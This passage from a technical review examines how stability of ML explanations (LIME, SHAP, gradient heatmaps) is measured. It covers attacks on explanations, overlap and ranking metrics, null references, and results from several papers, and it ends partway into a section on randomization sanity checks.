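| Footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The change for Jaccard confirms that attacks succeeded under it because of the replaced words. The results for position matching hardly change, because most of its mismatches come from words that moved. The results for RBO with p at 0.5 don't change, since an attack succeeds under it only if a different word takes first place. In the tweet about dogs, full credit for "toy" would raise the RBO score only from 28.9% to about 29.3%. "Tennis" rose to first place because LIME's scores changed, and credit for synonyms should not remove that difference.

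The near-zero rates for Jaccard and the footrule are still not good evidence that LIME is stable. The attack stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, so most successes are narrow. On the symptom texts, the median similarity of successful Jaccard attacks was 48% at the 50% threshold, so a few points of credit for synonyms are enough to turn such a success into a failure. The search also wasn't designed to lower the synonym-weighted score. A proper test would run the attack again using that measure to guide the search.

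The new Jaccard formula gives too low a score when words are replaced with perfect synonyms, because it adds the credit to the number of shared words but still counts the old and new words separately in the total. If an attacker replaces three of nine words with perfect synonyms, the score is 9/12, or 75%, instead of 100%. If the attacker replaces all nine, the score is 9/18, or 50%, which is the lowest possible with perfect synonyms, whatever happens to the ranking.

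Words with similar embeddings also do not always have similar meanings. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and these often include antonyms such as "good" and "bad". A measure based on embeddings can therefore count a replacement as similar even when it reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) proposes synonym weighting to make evaluations of explanations more trustworthy, but human readers would still need to check the replacements.

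### What a fair comparison would need

To compare measures fairly, researchers would have to score the same altered texts under all of them. They could run one search guided by each measure, pool the resulting texts, and report results for every combination of search measure and scoring measure. This would show whether an attack found with RBO also succeeds under Kendall's tau, and vice versa.

Each measure would also need its own threshold, and short and long texts would probably need different ones. To set a threshold, researchers could run LIME on the unchanged text as many times as the attack does, record the lowest similarity, and repeat this to find the level that the lowest similarity falls below by chance in only 5% of repetitions. An attack would count as a success only if it lowered the similarity below that level.

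The attack itself should also keep the model's predicted class the same and its probability nearly constant, and every search should have the same limits on replacements and on runs of LIME. Burger, Walter and Le found the computing time for long texts prohibitive even without these additions. Rescoring the altered texts they already have would take much less time, because it needs no new runs of LIME, and it would be enough to replace the mistaken Kendall figures.

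## Small image changes that move heatmaps

An attacker who targets a heatmap can change every pixel of the input image slightly without a viewer noticing, whereas one who targets a text explanation has to replace whole words. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for images that look like the original and get the same predicted class, but have a very different heatmap.

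The attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The search takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases a chosen measure of difference between the original and new heatmaps. It keeps the image whose heatmap differs most, among those the model still assigns to the original class. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original heatmap. The center-of-mass attack moves the heatmap's center of mass as far as possible.

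They attacked three kinds of heatmap for 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and compared the heatmaps by Spearman's rho and by the overlap of their top 1,000 pixels. The top 1,000 are about 2% of all the pixels, so two unrelated heatmaps would share about 2% of their top pixels.

Random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 8 brought the average overlap below 30% for all three kinds, and the attacks reduced it much further. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average overlap of 31% after noise, 9% after the center-of-mass attack and 5% after the top-k attack. These figures are for the same network and integrated gradients, the method that averages gradients along a path.

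The two attacks were about equally strong as measured by overlap and rho, but the center-of-mass attack changed the heatmaps more visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the center moved matched the visible change better than overlap or rho did. They also noted that noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps much the same, which makes an overlap below 30% hard to interpret.

### Counting nearby pixels as matches

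Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap is too strict because it treats a one-pixel shift as a complete miss. The effect depends on the shape of the highlighted area. Moving a solid square of 32 by 32 pixels one pixel to the side leaves 97% overlap, while moving a vertical line one pixel wide by the same amount leaves none. Gradient heatmaps are often speckled, so they behave more like the line.

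Their alternative counts a top pixel as matched if the other heatmap has a top pixel within w pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. A w of 1 gives a window of 3 by 3 pixels, and a w of 2 gives 5 by 5. The score has two versions:

- Recall is the share of the new top pixels that lie near an original one.
- Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new one nearby.

(These names are the reverse of the usual ones if the original heatmap is the reference.)

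In one photograph of a flower, the top 1,000 pixels before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.14. With w at 1, recall was 0.25 and precision was 0.37. With w at 2, recall rose to 0.40 and precision to 0.62. At that setting, 62% of the original pixels had a newly highlighted pixel close by, but 60% of the new pixels were not close to any original one. The attack had spread the highlighting out, which a single overlap score can't show.

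On two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), overlap after the top-k attack was about 40%, while precision with w = 1 was over 90%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack mostly causes local shifts. Recall on MNIST was only 62%, which gives this conclusion less support for that dataset.

A higher score is also weak evidence by itself, because enlarging the window can add matches but never remove any, whatever the attack did. The score rises even for unrelated heatmaps. If 100 new top pixels were scattered at random over a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the plain overlap would be 13%, but about 69% of the original top pixels would have a new one within one pixel.

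### Attacks compared with random noise

A better test is to count nearby pixels as matches and check whether attacks still change heatmaps more than noise does. Kamath and colleagues report scores for this comparison, using integrated gradients on normally trained models. Lower scores mean larger changes.

| Dataset | Change to the image | Overlap | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | Noise | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
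| | Top-k attack | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| | Center-of-mass attack | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | Noise | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | Center-of-mass attack | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Flower, w = 2 | Noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | Top-k attack | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| | Center-of-mass attack | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | Noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
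| | Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| | Center-of-mass attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Noise looks as strong as an attack in only one case, on Fashion-MNIST, where it lowers the overlap slightly more than the center-of-mass attack does. On the neighborhood scores, the attack looks stronger, but only by about a point.

On the larger images, the attacks are still far stronger than noise. On ImageNet, the gap between noise and the top-k attack grows from 26 points when measured by overlap to 56 when measured by recall. Ghorbani and colleagues' main finding therefore holds under the new measure, and the evidence for it is clearer because most of the damage that noise seemed to do was local.

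On ImageNet, the top-k attack is stronger under the recall version of the score, and the center-of-mass attack is stronger under the precision version.

Kamath and colleagues also redesigned the top-k attack to lower precision directly. The new attack was weaker than the original, even when measured by precision. This suggests that its search worked badly, so a better search might find larger changes than those in the table.

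A second proposed change to the measure is to choose top pixels that are not close together, to cover several important parts of an image instead of one. With this rule and w at 3, recall after the top-k attack on ImageNet rises from 0.28 to 0.73. Much of that rise could come from spacing alone, because the windows around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would cover about 61% of such an image, and pixels kept apart would cover more. A score of 0.73 may therefore reflect little more than the wide spread of both sets of pixels.

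A survey by Kamath and colleagues offers some support for the neighborhood score. They showed people a flower photograph with two heatmaps and asked which ones explained it well. For one attacked image, they counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with the neighborhood score. But this count includes people who said that both heatmaps explained the image well but were dissimilar, and that answer fits a low overlap too. Agreement also didn't rise with the score. It was higher (81%) for an image where precision was 0.52 than for the one where it was 0.93.

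### Adversarial training on small and large datasets

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images correctly even after an attacker has altered them to cause errors. Kamath and colleagues report that it makes heatmaps more stable on smaller datasets, but that this advantage disappears on larger ones. Their evidence for the second part is a test with random noise on ImageNet:

| Explanation method | Overlap, normal training | Overlap, adversarial training | Recall (w = 3), normal training | Recall (w = 3), adversarial training |
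|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GradSHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Whether adversarial training still has an advantage depends partly on the measure. It helps two of the six methods when measured by overlap but four when measured by recall, because the results for GradSHAP and integrated gradients reverse.

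Dataset size may not be the reason either. The tests that favored adversarial training on small datasets mostly used attacks, while the ImageNet test used only noise. With noise on MNIST, adversarial training lowered the overlap for five of the six methods, much as on ImageNet, but precision rose for the same five, so the order of the two models depends on the measure. The figures for the sixth method, layer-wise relevance propagation, are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error. On Fashion-MNIST, whose images are the same size as MNIST's, adversarial training raised the overlap for all six.

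### Training on one measure and reporting another

Other researchers have trained models to have stable heatmaps. They usually train on one measure and report others, because top-k overlap and Kendall's tau are unsuitable for training.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty to the training objective. For each image, a search looks for a nearby image that maximizes the sum of the absolute integrated gradients between the two, and training then reduces that sum. Their IG-NORM method adds this penalty to the ordinary error, and IG-SUM-NORM adds it to the error on the altered image. They then ran Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack and reported overlap and tau:

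| Dataset | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Overlap | 47% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| | Tau | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Overlap | 39% | 46% | 59% | 72% |
| | Tau | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Overlap | 54% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| | Tau | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Flower | Overlap | 8% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
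| | Tau | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The two measures rank the four methods differently on every dataset except MNIST. Chen and colleagues say their models are consistently better than adversarially trained ones. That holds for IG-SUM-NORM under both measures, but IG-NORM is slightly worse under tau on Fashion-MNIST and Flower, even though it is 13 points better under overlap on Fashion-MNIST. Normal training comes last in every row, so the finding that special training helps doesn't depend on the measure.

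For the normally trained model on Flower, tau is still 0.50 even though almost none of the original top pixels remain. The overlap in top pixels is 8%, and unrelated heatmaps would overlap by about 6% on these images. Tau doesn't reflect the extent of this change because the many unimportant pixels keep much of their order.

Chen and colleagues chose tau over rho because rho often looked too high when they inspected the heatmaps. But tau is usually lower than rho for the same two rankings, so its lower values alone don't show that it matches visual judgment better.

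Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained models so that the gradient points in a similar direction to the image, as measured by cosine similarity. On Flower, their method scored slightly lower than adversarial training on overlap (79.8% against 80.8%) and slightly higher on tau (0.849 against 0.841). On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the size of the effects depends more on the measure. Compared with normal training, their method raised overlap by only one percentage point but raised tau from 0.57 to 0.73. Adversarial training lowered overlap from 60% to 40% but left tau almost unchanged.

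Differences between papers can be larger than any of these. Adversarial training on Flower has an overlap of 56% in Chen and colleagues' results and 81% in Singh and colleagues'. Singh and colleagues nevertheless copy Chen and colleagues' figures for IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM into their comparison. On traffic signs, this makes IG-NORM look worse than normal training under tau (0.756 against 0.765), although it was clearly better than normal training in Chen and colleagues' results.

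Wang and Kong trained on cosine similarity. They objected to training on the sum of absolute differences because three altered heatmaps, all at a distance of 0.7 from the original by that measure, had very different values of tau. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) compares its method with theirs by overlap, tau and cosine similarity. The paper's printed formula for tau counts a pair of pixels only if the one listed first scores higher in both heatmaps, so two identical heatmaps would typically score around one half.

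A more direct approach is to train for a stable order among the top features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposed a measure of this stability called explanation ranking thickness. Its method trains on bounds for thickness because thickness itself is too hard to optimize directly. The paper reports that the method does not always beat others. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) later reported that thickness was a strong indicator of stable top features across seven datasets.

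*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows why a stability score needs to be read alongside accuracy. The researchers scaled each heatmap to the same length and searched for the small image change that rotated it most, with a penalty for changing the classifier's output. A score near zero means the heatmap's direction hardly changes. A normally trained image classifier scored 0.61. Replacing its activation functions with smoother ones after training lowered the score to 0.00, but also lowered accuracy from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Training with a larger learning rate instead lowered the score to 0.10 and raised accuracy to 83%.

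### Dividing by the change in the input or output

The measures so far don't account for how much the image or the output changed. Ratio measures divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input or the output. In the table, g(x) is the explanation of input x, f(x) is the model's output, x′ is a nearby input, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the Euclidean length. Each measure is the largest ratio found near x.

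| Measure | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ |
| Relative input stability | ‖(g(x′) − g(x)) / g(x)‖ / ‖(x′ − x) / x‖ |
| Relative output stability | ‖(g(x′) − g(x)) / g(x)‖ / ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ |

Max-sensitivity has no denominator and only limits how far x′ may be from x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the local Lipschitz estimate. The two relative measures, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2022, divide each feature's change by the feature's original value, with a small minimum to keep the denominator above zero.

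That division shifts the emphasis from large scores to small ones. Suppose an explanation gives two features scores of 1.00 and 0.01. In one test the first score falls to 0.80, and in another the second rises to 0.03. The input changes by the same amount in both tests. The Lipschitz estimate is ten times as large in the first test, because it uses the absolute change in score (0.20 against 0.02). Relative input stability is ten times as large in the second, because it uses the percentage change (200% against 20%).

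Relative measures have one advantage in that they stay the same when every score in an explanation is doubled. Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate would both double, so they can make a method look unstable just because its scores are large.

The Lipschitz estimate also depends on how small the search steps are. For example, a model that returns the larger of two inputs has a gradient of (1, 0) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01). The gradient changes by 1.41 and the input by 0.0141, a ratio of 100. If the inputs are (1.001, 1.000) and (1.000, 1.001), the ratio is 1,000. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 in both cases. The gradients of many image classifiers change abruptly in a similar way, so a finer search can raise the Lipschitz estimate of a gradient heatmap almost without limit.

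Both gradients in this example are correct, since the model depends on a different input at each point. Ghorbani and colleagues made the same point about their attacks. The heatmaps describe the network accurately before and after the change, but the network itself behaves differently at the two nearly identical images.

### Similar inputs according to the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests should separate weaknesses of the explanation method from weaknesses of the model. Two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. When the researchers added faint random noise to copies of an image, the model misclassified about half of them, and with slightly stronger noise it misclassified 85%.

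They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close together and the model's scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a set amount. They measure the average Euclidean distance between an image's explanation and the explanations of similar images. To produce the similar images, they train a small image generator for each original.

An existing sensitivity measure, which compares each image with nearby training images, ranked several explanation methods differently on well-trained and poorly trained models. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained model and fourth on the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both models for all three datasets.

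Kiourti and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence that their measure reflects the method rather than the model. A simpler possible cause is that the formula doesn't rescale the explanations, so a method with small scores would look stable on any model.

The limit on the output is also loose, allowing the class score to differ by 5. In a two-class model whose other score stays the same, that is enough to lower a probability from 99.3% to 50%. The printed training formula for the generator also penalizes differences smaller than the limit but not larger ones, which is the opposite of what the definition requires.

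A stricter limit would not fully separate the method's effects from the model's either. In the example where the model outputs the larger of two inputs, the output is 1.01 at both points, so they count as similar under any limit on the output, but their correct gradients do not overlap. A method could pass the test there only by giving both points a blurred explanation.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, may be an example of this. It was the second most stable method under the new measure but had the lowest fidelity, which is the correlation between the scores of a set of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are removed. Integrated gradients was among the least stable methods but had higher fidelity.

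## Repeated runs of the same explanation method

LIME and most SHAP programs rely on random samples, so their explanations can change even when the input and the model stay the same. Hwang and colleagues measured this variation for SHAP. On one loan dataset, almost no pairs of runs counted as different by Euclidean distance, but up to 65% did when compared by the overlap of their top three features.

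### Why two runs of SHAP differ

SHAP estimates what a model would predict from only some of its features. Most models can't accept missing values, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's records, called the background sample, and averages the predictions. To score an applicant's payment history, for example, it compares the average prediction using that history with the average using histories from the background sample. It repeats this comparison for many subsets of the other features.

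Two runs can therefore draw different background records, different feature subsets, or both. The program can use all 1,024 subsets of ten features, but sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so it uses a sample.

The background sample alone can noticeably change the scores. If the predictions for individual background records have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 100 records has a standard error of 0.01. Features whose scores differ by less than that can easily swap ranks between runs.

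Conti and colleagues used the same background data for all 50 of their runs. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical across runs. This is weak evidence of how stable SHAP would be if each run drew its own background sample.

### Five runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which combines many small trees), a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. They explained each test case five times, which gave ten pairs of runs per case.

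Each run used 100 background records, chosen in one of four ways:

- Random sampling draws records from the training data at random.
- PredStrat draws from five bands of predicted probability.
- CTE ("compress then explain") selects records that together resemble the whole training set.
- K-Means groups similar records into 100 clusters and uses the center of each.

On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs that exceeded the Euclidean reference rounded to 0% for every model under the first three methods. The share that exceeded the top-3 Jaccard reference ranged from 10% to 65%. With RBO and random sampling, the share was 23–42% for the decision tree and the two neural models.

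These are the results for the FT-Transformer with random sampling on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases where the leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

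On German Credit and Diabetes, SHAP looks stable when only the top feature is compared across runs, but much less stable when the top three are compared. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature is unreliable. It differs between runs 42.9% of the time, nearly half the 90% expected for two random rankings of ten features.

Retraining the model with SHAP's settings fixed also changed the explanations. On the two small datasets, retraining generally had a larger effect than rerunning SHAP, while on the two large ones it generally had a smaller effect.

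### Nearly equal scores

The likely cause is that many features have similar scores. For example, for the rejected loan applicant whose two explanations had no top-three features in common, the four highest median scores over five runs were 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. The score for credit amount varied from 0.018 to 0.088, enough to move that feature between first and sixth place.

That applicant is an extreme case, however. Hwang and colleagues compared the average Kendall distance between the five rankings with the average distance within sets of randomly disturbed rankings. Only 0.2% of the random sets disagreed as much as this applicant's explanations. For the median applicant in German Credit, 68% of the random sets disagreed as much as the explanations did, and three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

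Conti and colleagues measure how far apart two features' scores are relative to their variation between runs. Their measure runs from 0, if the two distributions of scores are identical, to 1, if they don't overlap. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the measure reaches their threshold of 0.9 when the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The feature with the lower mean would then score higher in about 3% of runs, assuming that the errors are independent. With a gap of one standard deviation, it would score higher in 24%.

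They also tested whether LIME's top features as a group were clearly separate from the rest. On data about customers leaving a company, the top six were separate in about 60% of cases, but the top four were separate in only about 30%. A cut-off between two features of nearly equal importance is unreliable, so the choice of the number of top features, k, can determine whether a method looks stable.

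Repeated runs agree more often when they use more background records. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 lowered the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. The standard error of an average over 1,600 records is a quarter of that for 100, but some features' scores are still too close to tell apart.

A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. On the same dataset, rankings for predictions close to 0 or 1 sometimes varied more than those for predictions near 0.5. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) found that epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated from how much several versions of a model disagree, was a more useful warning sign. Kendall's tau between explanations was lower when this uncertainty was high. But they tested this by adding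 noise to the inputs, so their result doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty would also predict variation between runs.

### How the null references work

A Euclidean distance of 0.05 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hwang and colleagues built one null reference for score sizes and another for rankings.

The reference for sizes uses a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among several features:

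1. Set the total of the scores to 0.4.
2. Choose a third of the features, rounded down, to be important. Give them 60–80% of the total on average, and divide the rest among the others.
3. Draw two explanations at random around those averages. A concentration parameter, from 5 to 15, controls how much they vary, with higher values giving less variation.
4. Calculate the average squared Euclidean distance between such pairs and take its square root.
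5. Repeat for every combination of settings, and use the lowest result as the threshold.

The average squared distance is

2T²/(κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(n − r))

where T is the total, κ the concentration, ρ the share given to the important features, r the number of important features and n the number of all features. For ten features, the lowest result comes from κ = 15 and ρ = 0.8, which give a threshold of 0.125.

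The reference for rankings uses a Mallows model, which makes rankings less likely the further they are from a central one:

1. Choose a central ranking.
2. Draw two rankings around it. Each pair of features in the opposite order to the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by q, which is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5.
3. Calculate the average Jaccard or RBO distance over 20,000 such draws.
4. Use the lowest average as the threshold. For top-3 Jaccard, this is about 0.30.

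### How much of the contrast comes from the references

Top-3 Jaccard distance has only four possible values: 0 if the two sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ, and 1 if all three differ. With a threshold of 0.30, any change in the set counts as exceeding the reference. Euclidean distance, by contrast, can take any small value without reaching its threshold.

Explanations that exceed the ranking reference also don't necessarily vary more than random rankings from the Mallows model. With q at 0.3, about 57% of ranking pairs from that model have different top-three sets, and about 46% have different leading features. The FT-Transformer's figures on Give Me Some Credit are lower, at 49% and 42.9%.

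The Euclidean threshold is probably too high for this dataset. The total of 0.4 is an average across datasets, and SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Only 6.7% of these borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, so most predictions are probably close to the average and most scores small. If the scores in an explanation total 0.08, moving the whole total from one feature to another gives a distance of only 0.113, below the threshold. Even with just 25 background records, none of the neural models' explanations on this dataset exceeded the threshold, while up to 32% did on ACS Income.

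A fairer test would apply both measures to the same random model. At the settings that produce the Euclidean threshold of 0.125, two draws from the Dirichlet model have different top-three sets about 39% of the time. The FT-Transformer's 49% is higher, but all or nearly all of its Euclidean distances are below the threshold. The contrast therefore remains when both measures use the same random model.

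Lowering the total to suit the dataset would weaken the contrast but probably not remove it. With a total of 0.1, the Euclidean threshold would be 0.031. Explanations from random background samples were on average only 0.006–0.010 away from those based on the full training data, so most pairs of runs would probably still count as stable. The raw frequencies, such as the change of leading feature in 42.9% of pairs, are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any reference.

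### Chance levels in other comparisons

Changing the null reference can reverse a conclusion even when the measure stays the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, examined explanations of models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. They measured how much the highest-scoring stretch of DNA overlaps the known binding site. For a site of length L in a window of length N, a randomly chosen stretch has an expected overlap of about L/(N − L + 1).

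However, binding sites tend to be near the middle of the window, so an explanation that always favors the middle does better than the uniform chance level. Han and Kim also calculated a center-biased chance level that allows for this. For two proteins in a published study, the overlap was 1.4 (SP1) and 1.5 (TBP) times the uniform chance level, but only 0.7 and 0.8 times the center-biased level. These figures are approximate because they come from a published graph.

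Heatmaps have a similar problem. Even uninformative ones are spread unevenly over an image, because each model processes the image on its own grid. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the chance level by scoring random maps the same way as real ones.

Cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), explanations from models with different training settings had an average cosine similarity of 0.754. The average was close to zero in a randomized control, but 0.511 and 0.536 in two other null comparisons. The agreement is therefore above chance in all three comparisons, but the margin ranges from about 0.22 to roughly 0.75.

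Chance agreement also depends on the number of features. Gan and colleagues measured the stability of feature rankings over 100 random splits of the data, on datasets with 7 to 13,244 features. When k is 10, two random rankings would have an average overlap of 0.34 for 16 features and less than 0.001 for 13,244. A raw score of 0.4 would therefore be close to chance with 16 features but far above it with 13,244.

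### Stable runs that disagree with the full data

K-Means greatly reduced the variation between runs, but its explanations often differed from those that used all the training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, K-Means produced a different top-three set from the full-background explanation in 89% of comparisons, versus 16% for CTE and 6% for random sampling. Across the five models, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%.

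Under Euclidean distance, K-Means was again further than random sampling from the full-background explanation, with averages of 0.026–0.051. The two methods therefore rank in the same order under both measures, but K-Means passes easily against the Euclidean threshold of 0.125 and usually fails by top-3 Jaccard.

A cluster center can combine values that no real borrower has, so SHAP compares the applicant with a different population. Hwang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a different target rather than an error. The evidence is clearest for the decision tree, because some neural models gave different outputs in the runs compared.

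### Comparisons between explanation methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations disagree. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and 24 said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. The researchers turned the answers into six measures of disagreement.

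They applied these to several datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features about criminal defendants. They used the top five features for the first four measures and all seven for the others. The last column gives the value expected if the rankings and signs were random.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance level on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both explanations | 0.71 |
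| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position with the same sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over the chosen features | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 |

On COMPAS, explanation methods agreed most when measured by feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement. These two measures also have the highest chance levels, so we can learn little about the explanations from this pattern. Differences between pairs of methods are more informative. Under every measure, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad and disagreed strongly with integrated gradients.

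For news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpreted this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But rank agreement counts only words that both methods rank in the same position, so moving a single word can lower it to zero even if both methods highlight the same words. The measure mislabeled as Kendall's tau in the word-replacement experiments also counts exact positions.

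On images, LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when each feature was a large region, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. The two comparisons used different methods and different features. They also used different measures, and a correlation over all pixels gives most of its weight to unimportant ones.

Hwang and colleagues cite the interviews in support of ranking measures. The argument that the top features are important applies to repeated runs of SHAP, but the objection to comparing raw scores does not, because two runs of the same method on the same model use the same units.

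### Do stability measures agree with one another?

Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than another, and treatments for it can distort SHAP explanations. Kara, in *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, ranked six treatments under 11 measures and calculated Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings. Here are some of the values:

| Measure | Agreement with Spearman's rho | Agreement with Euclidean distance |
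|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| RBO | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Top-5 Jaccard | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Top-10 Jaccard | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The ranking measures mostly agree about which treatments do best, and the two distances based on score size form a separate group. The value of −0.20 means that Euclidean distance and cosine similarity put nine of the 15 pairs of treatments in opposite orders.

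Cosine similarity also uses the scores themselves, yet it leads to the same conclusion as the ranking measures, probably because it ignores overall scale, as rankings do. The two distances are sensitive to scale, which may explain why their results differ.

Six treatments are too few for precise conclusions. The lowest agreement among the ranking measures is 0.47, and two unrelated rankings of six items would agree at least that well about 14% of the time.

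Explanations with high cosine similarity can still differ in their top features. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) made small changes to network traffic data that did not alter the predicted class. For XGBoost, the explanations before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.997 but a median top-5 Jaccard index of 0.667, which means that one of the top five features was replaced.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compared two measures for explanations of language models retrained with different random seeds. The signal-to-noise ratio did not properly reflect the relative relevance of words. Correlation with the average explanation reflected it better but could not show absolute differences for single words. They recommend using the correlation to compare many training setups and box plots to examine individual models.

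Correlated features cause a further problem, because two models can make similar predictions while relying on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test of 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, in which the order of 23% of the feature pairs was unstable.

Exact Jaccard counts a swap between two correlated features as a complete mismatch. *MCIR* (2026) also reports Group-Jaccard, which groups correlated features before comparing explanations. Some explanations had low exact Jaccard but higher Group-Jaccard, because different samples of the data produced explanations with different features from the same group. The Group-Jaccard score depends on how correlated features must be to share a group, and correlated features can have very different meanings. If an explanation changes from income to postcode, for example, Group-Jaccard could count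 it as stable even though an applicant would learn something quite different.

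## Heatmaps before and after a model is randomized

In one common test of heatmaps, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned, so a large change counts in favor of the method that produced it. A measure that exaggerates small differences therefore makes a method look better on this test. The same measure would make SHAP look worse in a comparison of two runs on the same applicant, where disagreement counts against the method.

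### The 2018 test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized networks in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and worked down until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer and kept the others as trained. They compared the heatmaps from before and after randomization using Spearman's rho (with and without absolute values), a correlation based on edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window.

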